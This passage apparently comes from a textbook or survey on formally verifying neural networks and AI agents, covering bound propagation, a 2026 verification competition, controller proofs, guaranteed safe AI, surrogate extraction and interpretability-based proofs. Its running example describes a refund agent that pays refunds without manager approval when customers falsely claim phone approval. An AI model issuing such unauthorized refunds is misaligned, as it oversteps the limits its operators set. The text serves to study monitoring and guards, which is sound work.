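y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

The output is always 0. *Bound propagation* tries to prove this for a whole range of inputs at once by computing each neuron's range from the ranges of the neurons before it.

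The simplest version is interval arithmetic. If x lies between 0 and 1, so does each hidden neuron. The difference between two numbers from 0 to 1 can be anything from −1 to 1, so interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1]. This range contains the true difference, 0, but is far too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent when they always have the same value.

A better method stores each neuron as a linear expression in the input. Here x is never negative, so ReLU(x) equals x and y = x − x = 0. Sets described by linear expressions with shared variables are called *zonotopes*. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) credits Gehr and colleagues with first using them on neural networks in 2018.

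Linear expressions become inexact when x can have either sign, because ReLU(x) bends at 0. For x between −1 and 1, the usual zonotope method encloses ReLU(x) in the strip between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. It does this separately for each neuron and doesn't record that both neurons have the same value, so it allows their difference to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5.

| Range of x | Interval arithmetic | Linear expressions | Separate cases for x < 0 and x ≥ 0 |
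|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 |

All three methods are sound, because the computed range contains every value the network can produce. If the range lies within the permitted outputs, the property is proved. If it doesn't, the network may violate the property or the bounds may be too loose.

### Exact search and its cost

The last column of the table shows how to get an exact answer. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns 0. If we fix which of these each neuron does, the network becomes linear, and a standard solver can decide the property. But n neurons have up to 2^n combinations, so practical tools use *branch and bound*. They compute bounds, split the problem into two cases if the bounds are inconclusive, and drop every case the bounds settle.

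Some networks will defeat any such shortcut, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for all of them would also solve a large family of notoriously hard problems. One of these is 3-SAT, the question of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron

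ReLU((1 − a) + b + (1 − c) − 2)

returns 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. Let the output y₁ be 1 minus the sum of one such neuron per clause, so that y₁ reaches 1 only if every clause is true. A network's inputs can also be fractions, so a second output y₂ adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables. For inputs between 0 and 1, this sum is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. Asking whether the network can produce y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 is then the same as asking whether the clauses have a solution.

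Many networks that people train are much easier to verify than this worst case. A standard test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and therefore up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations. The original verification runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 test properties within a time limit of about two minutes each.

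### What current tools can verify

That result comes from an annual contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen tools took part, and the main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives its results on five of the 24 benchmarks.

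| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | A rule about the advice holds throughout a range of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Limited changes to one or more pixels do not alter the class | 18 of 18 |
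| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Limited changes to the pixels do not alter the class | 177 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to the pixels do not alter the class | 123 of 200 |

The shares are not comparable across rows, because the designers of the last two benchmarks removed problems that a simple method could solve. The image properties are also local. Each proof covers one picture and its near neighbours, so the 18 proofs about VGGNet16 don't apply to any other pictures.

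Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that counted as incorrect, including the winner, which gave one. Agate had the most, with 955, but its developer traced many of these to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can detect a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample.

One tool, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 properties of the transformers, 77 more than the winner. Its perfect score is weak evidence, because ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere and the benchmark's designers had already removed most pictures with known counterexamples, which makes a false proof hard to catch. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

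Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its results at every step, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic may fail when the network runs. On a benchmark of 50 cruise-control properties, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and refuted the other 16, while another tool, Vibecheck, refuted 17. At least one property must therefore have received both a proof and a counterexample, yet neither tool lost points. The rules allow this if the counterexample counts as a violation only with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the network's output, which is probably what happened.

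### The network inside its environment

The competition is mostly about a single run of a network, but a promise about an agent is about the closed loop of policy and environment. Four methods can prove such promises for trained controllers, in which the network itself is the policy.

| Method | Input | Output | Scale | What the environment model must provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | Network, starting region, equations of motion | A region that contains every state the system can reach | Usually seconds of operation | Correct equations and limits on disturbances |
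| Probabilistic model checking | Trained policy, finite environment model, formula | A probability or a verdict | Hundreds of states in a medical example | Correct transition probabilities |
| Certificates | Network, dynamics, a candidate function | A guarantee without a time limit | Two to six state variables in competition examples | Correct dynamics, including the noise |
| Differential dynamic logic with network verification | Network and a proven set of safe actions | A guarantee without a time limit | Cruise control, collision avoidance, steering | Correct equations, including how often the controller acts |

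**Reachability analysis** repeats bound propagation at each time step. Suppose a drone is x metres from its target position, and each second its network moves it by −0.5x, halving the distance. If x starts between 0 and 4, the true range after two seconds is 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic treats the position and the correction as unrelated, so it returns −2 to 4 after one second and −4 to 5 after two. Its range grows even though the drone is approaching its target. Zonotopes avoid the error in this example, but with a real network and nonlinear dynamics some error remains and accumulates. Longer runs therefore need tighter bounds, which take more computation.

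**Probabilistic model checking** works on environments with finitely many states. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects trained policies to the model checker Storm. While building its model, Storm calls the policy to get its action in each state. The result is a table like the one for the refund agent's closed loop, and Storm uses it to compute the probability of any event that a PCTL formula can describe.

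The method doesn't use the network's internals, so the number of states matters more than the network's size. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to a simulation of intensive care with hundreds of states. The checker can compute the probability that a patient survives under a policy, then repeat the calculation with one of the policy's input features removed to measure how much the policy depends on that feature. These probabilities apply to real patients only to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

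For environments with continuous states, Edoardo Bacci and David Parker divide the states into regions and bound what the policy might do in each. Their method gives an upper limit on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. Finer regions give a tighter limit, but the number of regions rises steeply with the number of state variables.

The first approach could work for a language-model agent if its harness built every prompt from a few fixed fields. With ten bands of refund amounts, two approval states and six possible counts of past refusals, there would be only 120 prompts. An auditor could estimate the model's action probabilities for each one and calculate the breach rate. If the prompt also included the customer's own words, there would be too many possible prompts to list.

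**Certificates** avoid following the run at all. The proof that the refund agent's breach probability is at most 0.16 used one: a value for each state that never rises, on average, from one decision to the next. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *supermartingale*. Suppose gusts of wind now push the drone each second by a random distance with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the certificate be V(x) = x². After one step its expected value is

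(0.5x)² + 1 = 0.25x² + 1,

which is at least 2 below x² whenever the drone is 2 metres or more from its target. If the drone starts within 3 metres, V is at most 9. At 10 metres, where the drone would hit a wall, V is 100. Since V falls on average, the probability of hitting the wall before coming within 2 metres of the target is at most 9/100. The expected time until one or the other happens is at most 9/2 = 4.5 seconds.

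For a trained controller that moves the drone by g(x), the same argument requires (x + g(x))² ≤ x² − 3 at every distance between 2 and 10 metres. A network verifier can check this condition because it covers a definite region. When a system is too complicated for anyone to guess a suitable V, researchers train a second network to provide it and verify both networks together.

The 2026 competition included certificates that a system without randomness stays safe or returns to a stable state. One benchmark had 12 networks for control tasks with two to six state variables, and the best tools proved six correct and refuted the other six. To make verification easier, another benchmark replaced a quadrotor's equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate them. The proofs hold for the approximate quadrotor, and applying them to a real one requires a separate bound on the approximation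 error.

### An axiomatic proof that yields a condition on the network

The fourth method uses *differential dynamic logic*, which extends Hoare's approach to programs that include differential equations. A single proof can then cover a controller's decisions and the physical system's motion between them. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses this logic to derive a condition the network must satisfy, then checks it with a network verifier.

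Their running example is a car that follows another at a constant speed. The proof starts with a *control envelope*, a rule that permits several accelerations in each situation and leaves the choice between them open. A simplified version shows how it works. Let p be the gap in metres and v the speed at which the gap is closing. If the car can brake at 5 m/s², stopping the approach takes v²/10 metres, so the invariant is

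p > v²/10.

Suppose the controller acts at least once a second. An acceleration a is safe if the invariant still holds one second later:

p − (v + a/2) > (v + a)²/10.

At v = 10, keeping the speed constant (a = 0) requires a gap of more than 20 metres, and accelerating at 2 m/s² requires more than 25.4 metres. At a gap of 22 metres, the network may therefore output a = 0 but not a = 2 m/s².

A person uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove once that any controller that stays within the envelope never crashes. Software then extracts the envelope's condition as a formula, and a network verifier tries to prove that the network's output satisfies it in every situation covered by the invariant. If this succeeds, the guarantee applies to the network for a journey of any length. The envelope could also serve as a guard at run time, though after a successful proof it would never have to block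 anything.

The condition contains squared terms, but the standard network verifiers then accepted only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second tool that approximates the nonlinear conditions, then checks exactly any possible violations the approximation finds. On a network for vertical collision avoidance, they proved safety over unlimited time for some scenarios. For unsafe scenarios, they listed all the regions where the network could go wrong, which developers can use for retraining or for a fallback controller.

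### What nobody has proved about language models

For the refund agent, the corresponding condition is that the model never calls the refund tool when the prompt contains no approval. No current verifier can prove this for a large language model, and for most such models it is false. A model that samples its words at random normally gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible refund call also has a probability above zero. Only a guard, or a restriction on which tokens the model may choose, can make the strict rule true.

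We can still prove bounds on the probability for a single prompt. Suppose an auditor computes the exact probabilities of the most likely replies, and these add up to 0.97. If refund calls account for 0.08 of this and harmless replies for 0.89, the probability of a refund call lies between 0.08 and 0.11, because the remaining replies have a total probability of 0.03. A slightly different email from the customer requires a new calculation.

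Proofs about many prompts are out of reach partly because transformers, the networks behind language models, have attention layers that are hard to bound. These layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input and pass the results through a function called softmax. Researchers are working on tighter bounds for these steps, as in *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026). Writing a reply also runs the network once per token, and each chosen token feeds into the next run, so a single model call is itself a closed loop. Size alone doesn't explain the difficulty, since VGGNet16 has more parameters than the smallest version of GPT-2.

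The transformers in the competition had two or three layers and classified small pictures. For text, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies single attention heads of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, on sets of paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse models of up to about two billion parameters, but bound each layer separately because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) expects proofs of individual properties to become feasible for models with billions of parameters, but notes that most current defences for language models have no provable guarantee.

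Choosing which region of inputs to check is a larger problem. A picture has natural neighbours, which differ slightly in the brightness of each pixel, but a sentence does not, so researchers work with the lists of numbers that represent its words. Ladner and Althoff enclose the numbers for a word and its synonyms in a single region. For the sentence classifiers in the competition, the region is a box around the numbers for a sentence's known paraphrases.

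Both regions contain points that match no real text, and a new paraphrase may fall outside them. The tools found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 sentence properties, but a counterexample may be a point that no sentence would produce. Some robustness properties also fail for real sentences. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, GPT-2's next-word prediction changed in 21% of cases.

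A property such as "the model is honest" has no region. A verifier needs a set of inputs and a condition on outputs, both written in numbers, but whether a statement is honest depends on the facts and on what the model has learned about them. The reply "Your refund is on its way" can be honest on Monday and dishonest on Tuesday, even with the same prompt, if the payment fails in between. The harness can check a narrower rule, that the agent never reports a refund that isn't in the payment record. This check covers only one kind of false statement, and it needs no proof about the network.

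### When the weights or the environment change

A proof about a network covers one set of weights. If retraining changes one weight in the tiny network from 1 to 1.01, the output becomes ReLU(1.01x) − ReLU(x), which reaches 0.01 at x = 1. The theorem "y is always 0" is then false, though a weaker theorem, such as "y stays below 0.1", would still hold. Some tools, including the latest version of the competition entrant NNV, can prove a property for a range of weights. But this helps only if the new weights stay within that range, and a vendor that replaces a hosted model sets no limit on how much the weights change.

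A change in the environment can be just as damaging, even if the network stays the same. In the cruise-control example, the network may hold the car's speed at a gap of 22 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, because the car in front drives at a constant speed. Suppose the car in front brakes at 5 m/s² for one second. The gap shrinks to 9.5 metres and the closing speed rises to 15 m/s. Reducing the closing speed to zero now takes 22.5 metres, so the cars collide even though the network satisfied its proven condition throughout.

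The remedy is to prove safety for a model in which the front car may brake. This requires larger gaps between the cars, and the existing network may fail the new condition. A deployed system therefore needs a monitor for the proof's assumptions about the environment, as well as for the agent's actions, to detect when the proof no longer applies.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues that developers of AI systems above some level of risk or capability should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in the systems' safety, just as critical infrastructure has to meet strict safety standards. Its approach combines three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in that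 world model. The cruise-control proof has all three on a small scale.

The most serious objection concerns the world model. Equations describe a car well, but nobody has equations for customers, managers or markets. A defender can reply that a world model can allow people to do anything instead of predicting what they will do. The earlier bound of 1/3 on the refund agent's breach rate holds for any manager for this reason, but such caution made it about twice the actual rate. If the model constrains nothing, the only provable properties are those that a guard could enforce.

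Another objection, that nobody can specify "harm" precisely, counts more against guarantees for general-purpose assistants than against those for narrow systems, where engineers already have numerical limits. One competition benchmark contains networks that plan the operation of a power grid, with limits on voltage, power flow and generation. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the benchmark's 69 problems, proving that violations stay within a tolerance in 62 and finding larger violations in six.

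Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that systems with guarantees could plausibly remain competitive with those without. Evidence from image classifiers is discouraging. One network trained specifically for verification classified 84% of pictures correctly on the standard test CIFAR-10, and for 66% a verifier could prove that very small changes to the picture would not alter the network's answer. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% correctly. Guarantees may reduce accuracy less in other tasks, but nobody has shown this for language models.

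By 2026, researchers had met the standard for some small controllers but not for any complete large language model. The approach also allows a small verified component to check the actions of a large unverified model. The guard proofs and Tether's rule engine are examples, but their guarantees cover only written rules.

AI systems may also reduce the work that verification takes. Vibecheck's developers wrote it with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in two months, and it finished second in the competition with no incorrect answers. This is good evidence that AI can help build verifiers, though a false proof would have gone undetected unless some tool found a counterexample. People would still have to write the world model and the specification, and defend both when conditions change.

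## Recovering a readable meaning from a trained model

No verifier can yet prove a useful property of a large language model from its weights. Another approach is to look for a *surrogate*, a smaller object that behaves like the model and has a known semantics. Decision trees, automata and short programs can serve as surrogates. A solver can analyse the surrogate, but the result applies to the model only as far as the two agree.

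### What it means for a surrogate to follow a network

A network and its surrogate work with different data, so comparing them requires an *abstraction*, a function that maps the network's data to the surrogate's. For the refund agent, it might reduce a whole conversation to "approval" or "no approval", and a written reply to "ask", "refund" or "stop". The surrogate is then a table that gives an action for each of the two situations. It follows the network on a conversation x if

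abstract(network(x)) = surrogate(abstract(x)).

Abstracting the network's reply must give the same result as running the surrogate on the abstracted conversation. Suppose a customer without approval writes that a lamp arrived broken, and the network replies "Let me check with a manager." The reply abstracts to "ask". The conversation abstracts to "no approval", for which the surrogate's table also gives "ask", so the two results match.

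If the equation holds for every conversation, anything proved about the surrogate's choice of actions is also true of the network's. In practice, researchers establish a weaker claim, that it holds with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The share of inputs on which it holds is the surrogate's *fidelity*. A fidelity figure means little without the distribution, because a surrogate can match a network on ordinary emails and fail on hostile ones. (The equation assumes a network that always gives the same answer. For a random policy, one compares probabilities, as with the distances between policies above.)

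### Distilling a policy into a decision tree

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the current state, and each path through the questions ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train such trees to imitate networks that play games or control machines. Their method, VIPER, builds on an older one called DAGGER:

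1. Let the network act, and record each state with the action it chose.
2. Train a tree on these records.
3. Let the tree act, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add the new records, train another tree, and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

The third step is needed because the tree's mistakes lead it into states that the network would never have visited.

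VIPER also gives more weight to states in which a wrong action loses more reward. Bastani and colleagues use a corridor example to show that judging a student by agreement alone can favour one that collects no reward. In a version with 100 decisions, the network walks left almost to the end and then steps down to collect a reward of 300. A student that always goes left matches 99 of the network's 100 decisions but misses the step down and gets nothing. A student that always goes right matches only one decision but reaches another reward of 299.5 at the far end.

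The table shows the trees that VIPER produced.

| Task | Nodes | Tree's score | Network's score | What was proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps, with simplified physics |
| A toy version of the game Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | It never loses, after a repair |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | At five states, how far the inputs can change before the action does |
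| A simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

With the weighting, the Atari tree had 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for DAGGER's. Checking the tree at one state took less than three seconds. For a comparable network, a network verifier took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the same five states and timed out on the fifth after an hour.

Trying to prove that a policy is correct can reveal failures that testing misses. In toy Pong, the tree had a perfect score over 50 games, but the solver Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues tried adding a question to the tree and, separately, lengthening the paddle. With either change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses.

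The original network did not fail from that starting position, though Bastani and colleagues say they cannot know whether it fails from others. Distillation therefore introduced a fault and may also have removed others. The proof covers only the tree, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the tree instead of the network.

A tree that a solver can check may still be too large for a person to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through VIPER's deeper trees themselves, even though a program can always list the conditions that led to an action. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees also don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

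For language-model agents, the inputs are a bigger obstacle. The Atari tree took seven numbers as input, such as the ball's position, although its teacher took the whole screen. A tree for the refund agent could use the amount and the approval status, but it would leave out most of what the customer wrote.

### Extracting an automaton

A person designed the approval monitor, an automaton with the states "locked", "unlocked" and "violated". Researchers can also extract automata from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal list of numbers called the state vector. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) presents a method for doing this with networks that accept or reject strings.

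One way to recover a readable automaton from a trained network is to use L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether the automaton accepts a particular string, which can be answered by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, on which string it fails. Testing strings one at a time cannot confirm that the proposed automaton is correct, because there are infinitely many strings.

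Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by dividing the network's state vectors into regions, which gives a second, rougher automaton. When the two automata classify a string differently, the method checks the string against the network. If L*'s automaton misclassified it, the string goes back to L* as a counterexample. Otherwise the regions were too coarse, and the method splits one of them. The process ends when the automata agree or time runs out.

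For networks trained on random languages that need ten states, most of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states. They matched the networks on at least 99.8% of test strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either is equivalent to the network.

The counterexamples are more reliable than the automata, because running the network confirms each one. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that this network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling for 400 seconds found no such error. The method never produced a usable automaton for this network. The last complete automaton it proposed had 134 states and was almost no better than guessing.

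da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, extend extraction to transformers and to languages with nested brackets. Their method needs only the network's yes-or-no answers. It accepts a proposal if a random sample contains no disagreement, and the size of the sample gives a statistical guarantee. To be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is at most 1%, the first check needs about 370 samples and the tenth about 990. The guarantee applies to the distribution that generated the samples, which need not resemble the inputs the network will meet in use.

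da Silva and Yovine also expose a blind spot in the method they build on, which records "reject" for every string with unmatched brackets without asking the network. A network that accepts every string at all would therefore yield the same grammar as a perfect bracket checker. Their version does ask the network about such strings. For one transformer trained on brackets, the automaton grew from two states to 53 because the network also accepted malformed strings. The grammar for well-formed strings stayed the same, so a reader who saw only the grammar would not have noticed.

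An agent's events contain amounts and order numbers, so they don't form a small alphabet. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses recorded traces to learn automata that can handle an infinite alphabet. The method applies to recurrent networks, not to the transformers behind today's agents.

### Reading a transformer as a program

Gail Weiss and colleagues designed the programming language RASP in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. A RASP program handles all positions of a text at once. For each position, it can *select* a set of positions and *aggregate* their values. It can also apply a function separately at each position. Selecting and aggregating correspond to a transformer's attention layers, and the functions applied at each position correspond to the layers between them.

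*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes two later steps. David Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into transformers. Dan Friedman and colleagues trained restricted transformers that convert directly into readable programs.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from ordinary trained transformers. They first translate the network into a program that computes exactly the same function, provided that one of its operations, layer normalisation, can be replaced by a linear one. This program can be enormous. They then delete every part whose removal barely changes the output and replace learned tables with standard operations where possible. One four-layer network, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, became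 a program of 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced it to three lines, which count the characters and output the most common one.

Another program checks brackets nested up to four deep, with "a" as the opening bracket and "b" as the closing one. Its attention step computes the share of each symbol in the text so far, including a single start marker. After "start a a b", the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 1/2 for "a" and 1/4 for "b". Since there is only one marker, dividing by its share turns shares into counts. The next step applies three conditions:

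```
"a" may follow    if  count(a) - count(b) < 4
"b" may follow    if  count(a) > count(b)
the text may end  if  count(a) = count(b)
```

A person can check these conditions against the definition of the language. What the conditions establish about the network depends on how faithfully the program reproduces it. Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program and the network give the same answers on at least 90% of inputs, so the two may differ on up to one input in ten.

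The success of decompilation depended on how well the network had learned its task. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of fewer than 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Where a network performed well on the longer inputs, decompilation succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of 14 formal languages. It failed for all six tasks and languages on which no network did.

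Each network had at most four layers and performed a single task. Huang and colleagues think a simple program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, but might describe parts of one. Nobody has tested the method on a language model.

### Checking the steps as well as the answers

A surrogate can give the right answers through a different computation from the network's, and may then fail on new inputs. *Causal abstraction* tests whether the two computations match. The surrogate is a causal diagram, in which variables influence one another, and the researcher proposes where in the network each variable is stored.

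Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that one group of neurons in the refund agent records whether a manager has approved. The researcher runs the network on a conversation without approval and on one with approval, then copies the activity of those neurons from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now issue the refund, just as the diagram does when someone sets "approved" to true. This swap is called an *interchange intervention*, and the share of swaps that produce the predicted result measures how well the diagram fits the network.

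*Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) credits Atticus Geiger and colleagues with first applying causal abstraction to neural networks. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues later extended the theory to express degrees of faithfulness and showed that many existing interpretability methods fit within it (*Causal Abstraction*, 2023). According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers studying large language models can be seen as aiming for an approximate match.

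Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that interchange tests compare outputs without directly comparing internal states. They propose four axioms that draw on *abstract interpretation*, a 1970s theory for analysing programs through simplified data. The interval arithmetic in the previous section is an example. An analyst divides the network and its description into matching parts. For each part, the analyst supplies one function that translates the network's internal numbers into the description's terms and another that translates back. The analyst then checks whether the four axioms hold.

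| | One part at a time | All parts up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states | Starting from the network's own state, does this part of the description predict the next one? | After running the description from the start, does its state still match the network's? |
| Final answer | Does it stay the same if this part of the description replaces the network's? | Does it stay the same if the description replaces everything so far? |

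The right-hand column is needed because errors add up. If each of ten parts is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole chain may be wrong on up to 50%.

Palumbo and colleagues estimate the error rate for each question on test inputs. Their axioms allow errors and hold for one distribution of inputs, so they are weaker than the requirements of classical abstract interpretation, which has to cover every possible run.

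They tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula with five variables and ten clauses has a solution. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas. According to their analysis, the first layer splits the formula into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons test possible assignments of true and false to the variables, and the network answers "yes" if any of these neurons is strongly active. They wrote two descriptions of the neurons. In the simpler one, each neuron is active if any assignment on its list solves the formula. The other uses a decision tree for each neuron. The table gives upper 95% confidence limits on the error rates.

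| Error | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| The description predicts the neurons' activity wrongly | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| The description gives a different final answer from the network | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple lists match the network's answers more closely but describe its inner workings less accurately. An auditor who checked only how well they matched the answers would have chosen the less accurate account of how the network reaches them.

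The results also depend on how finely the analyst compares states, because an abstraction that is too coarse can make almost any explanation pass. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to an earlier explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The explanation matched perfectly when they treated internal states as equal if their later effects were identical. When they instead rounded the numbers in those states to one decimal place, one step of the explanation failed on essentially every input.

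### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

The proofs so far in this section all concern the surrogate. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024, a different team from COOL-MC's) uses an explanation to prove something about the network itself. The team trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention layer and about 8,300 parameters, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

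The network has 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so running it on all of them proves its exact accuracy. This method becomes impractical for longer inputs. The alternative starts with an explanation of how the network works. Its attention to a number increases by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and it copies the number it attends to.

The first shortcut works because attention computes a weighted average. To show that a network handles a list of four different numbers correctly, it is enough to check related lists with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. This leaves at most 64^3, or about 262,000, combinations of values, with a few cases for each. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, for example by replacing the attention table with a simple rule based on the size of each number and assuming the worst case for whatever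 the rule leaves out.

| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three values | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the last number's direct effect on the output | 2^21 | 63.3% |
| The same simplification, with a cruder bound on its error | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is sixteen times shorter than the second but loses another 25 points.

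These bounds are true even if the explanation is wrong, because Gross and colleagues prove that their calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this design, whatever its weights. A bad explanation only makes the bound looser. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other methods. Gross and colleagues saw some evidence of this in their own networks, where the bounds tended to be tighter when the simple attention rule fitted more closely.

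The last row of the table shows the main obstacle to larger networks. A proof has to assume that all the small unexplained effects combine in the most harmful way, although in practice they largely cancel out. Gross and colleagues found that simplifying each of the four matrices behind the attention table separately made the bound worthless, even though the combined table was very close to the simple rule. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Their networks also lack the layers that language models have between attention layers.

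### When the disagreements are the violations

Suppose a shop requires a manager's approval for every refund and has distilled its refund model into a decision tree that checks only for that approval. The tree pays if a manager has approved and requests approval otherwise, so it plainly never breaks the rule. The model does the same, except that it also pays immediately when a customer claims that a manager agreed by phone. If one customer in a hundred makes this claim, the tree matches the model's first decision in 99% of runs, and the model breaks the rule in the other 1%.

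Fidelity does support a limited conclusion. As long as the tree and the model choose the same actions, they produce the same run, so

model's breach rate ≤ tree's breach rate + probability that they disagree at some point in a run.

In this example the bound is 0 + 1%, which is also the model's actual breach rate. If the two could disagree at every decision, the bound would grow with the length of the run, like the earlier bound on the distance between two policies. A promise of at most one breach in a thousand runs would require agreement throughout at least 99.9% of runs, and a promise of no breaches would require agreement throughout every possible run.

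The 1% also depends on customers behaving as they did when the shop measured the fidelity. If dishonest customers learn what to write to make the model breach the rule, it will do so in all of their runs, even though the tree's measured fidelity is still 99%.

The shop can avoid the problem by deploying the tree, as VIPER's designers intended, or by using it as a guard that blocks any refund the tree would not make. The guard would enforce the approval rule whatever the model did. But here the tree only repeats a rule the shop had already written down, so distillation adds nothing to the guarantee.

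If the shop keeps the model unguarded, an auditor should measure the tree's fidelity separately for the actions that matter. The tree reproduces none of the model's unapproved refunds, so its fidelity on breaches is 0%. The auditor can calculate this figure only after finding some breaches, and the tree does not help find them because its single question does not cover the customer's claim about the phone call.

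## Testing with a formal specification as the judge

An auditor can look for examples of breaches by running the agent on many test orders. Each run then needs a judge, called a *test oracle*, to decide whether it was right. (LLMbda's "oracle", a table of model replies, is unrelated.) *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) describes the lack of a reliable judge, known as the *oracle problem*, as a central challenge in testing systems whose correct output is not readily known. The refund agent is such a system, because many replies to an angry customer may be acceptable and nobody has listed them.

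### A judge from each style of semantics

A tester can use an operational semantics as an executable reference by running its rules and the real harness on the same stored replies. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, use a simpler version without a complete set of rules. They replace the model's answers with fixed ones, called *mocks*, and check assertions about the resulting trace. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) recommends storing the exact reply that exposed a failure, such as an odd tool argument, so that developers can test a repair without waiting for the model to produce that reply again. These tests check only the harness, because the fixed replies replace the model.

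A denotational semantics supplies a distribution to compare test results with. Under that distribution, about 154 of 1,000 runs of the refund agent should end in a breach. If 190 of 1,000 runs of a new version do, the policy or the environment has almost certainly changed, since chance alone would produce that many only about once in a thousand such tests. Nobody has the exact distribution for a real model, so the tester uses a sample from the earlier version. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes *model equality testing*, which compares a hosted model's outputs with a reference distribution in this way.

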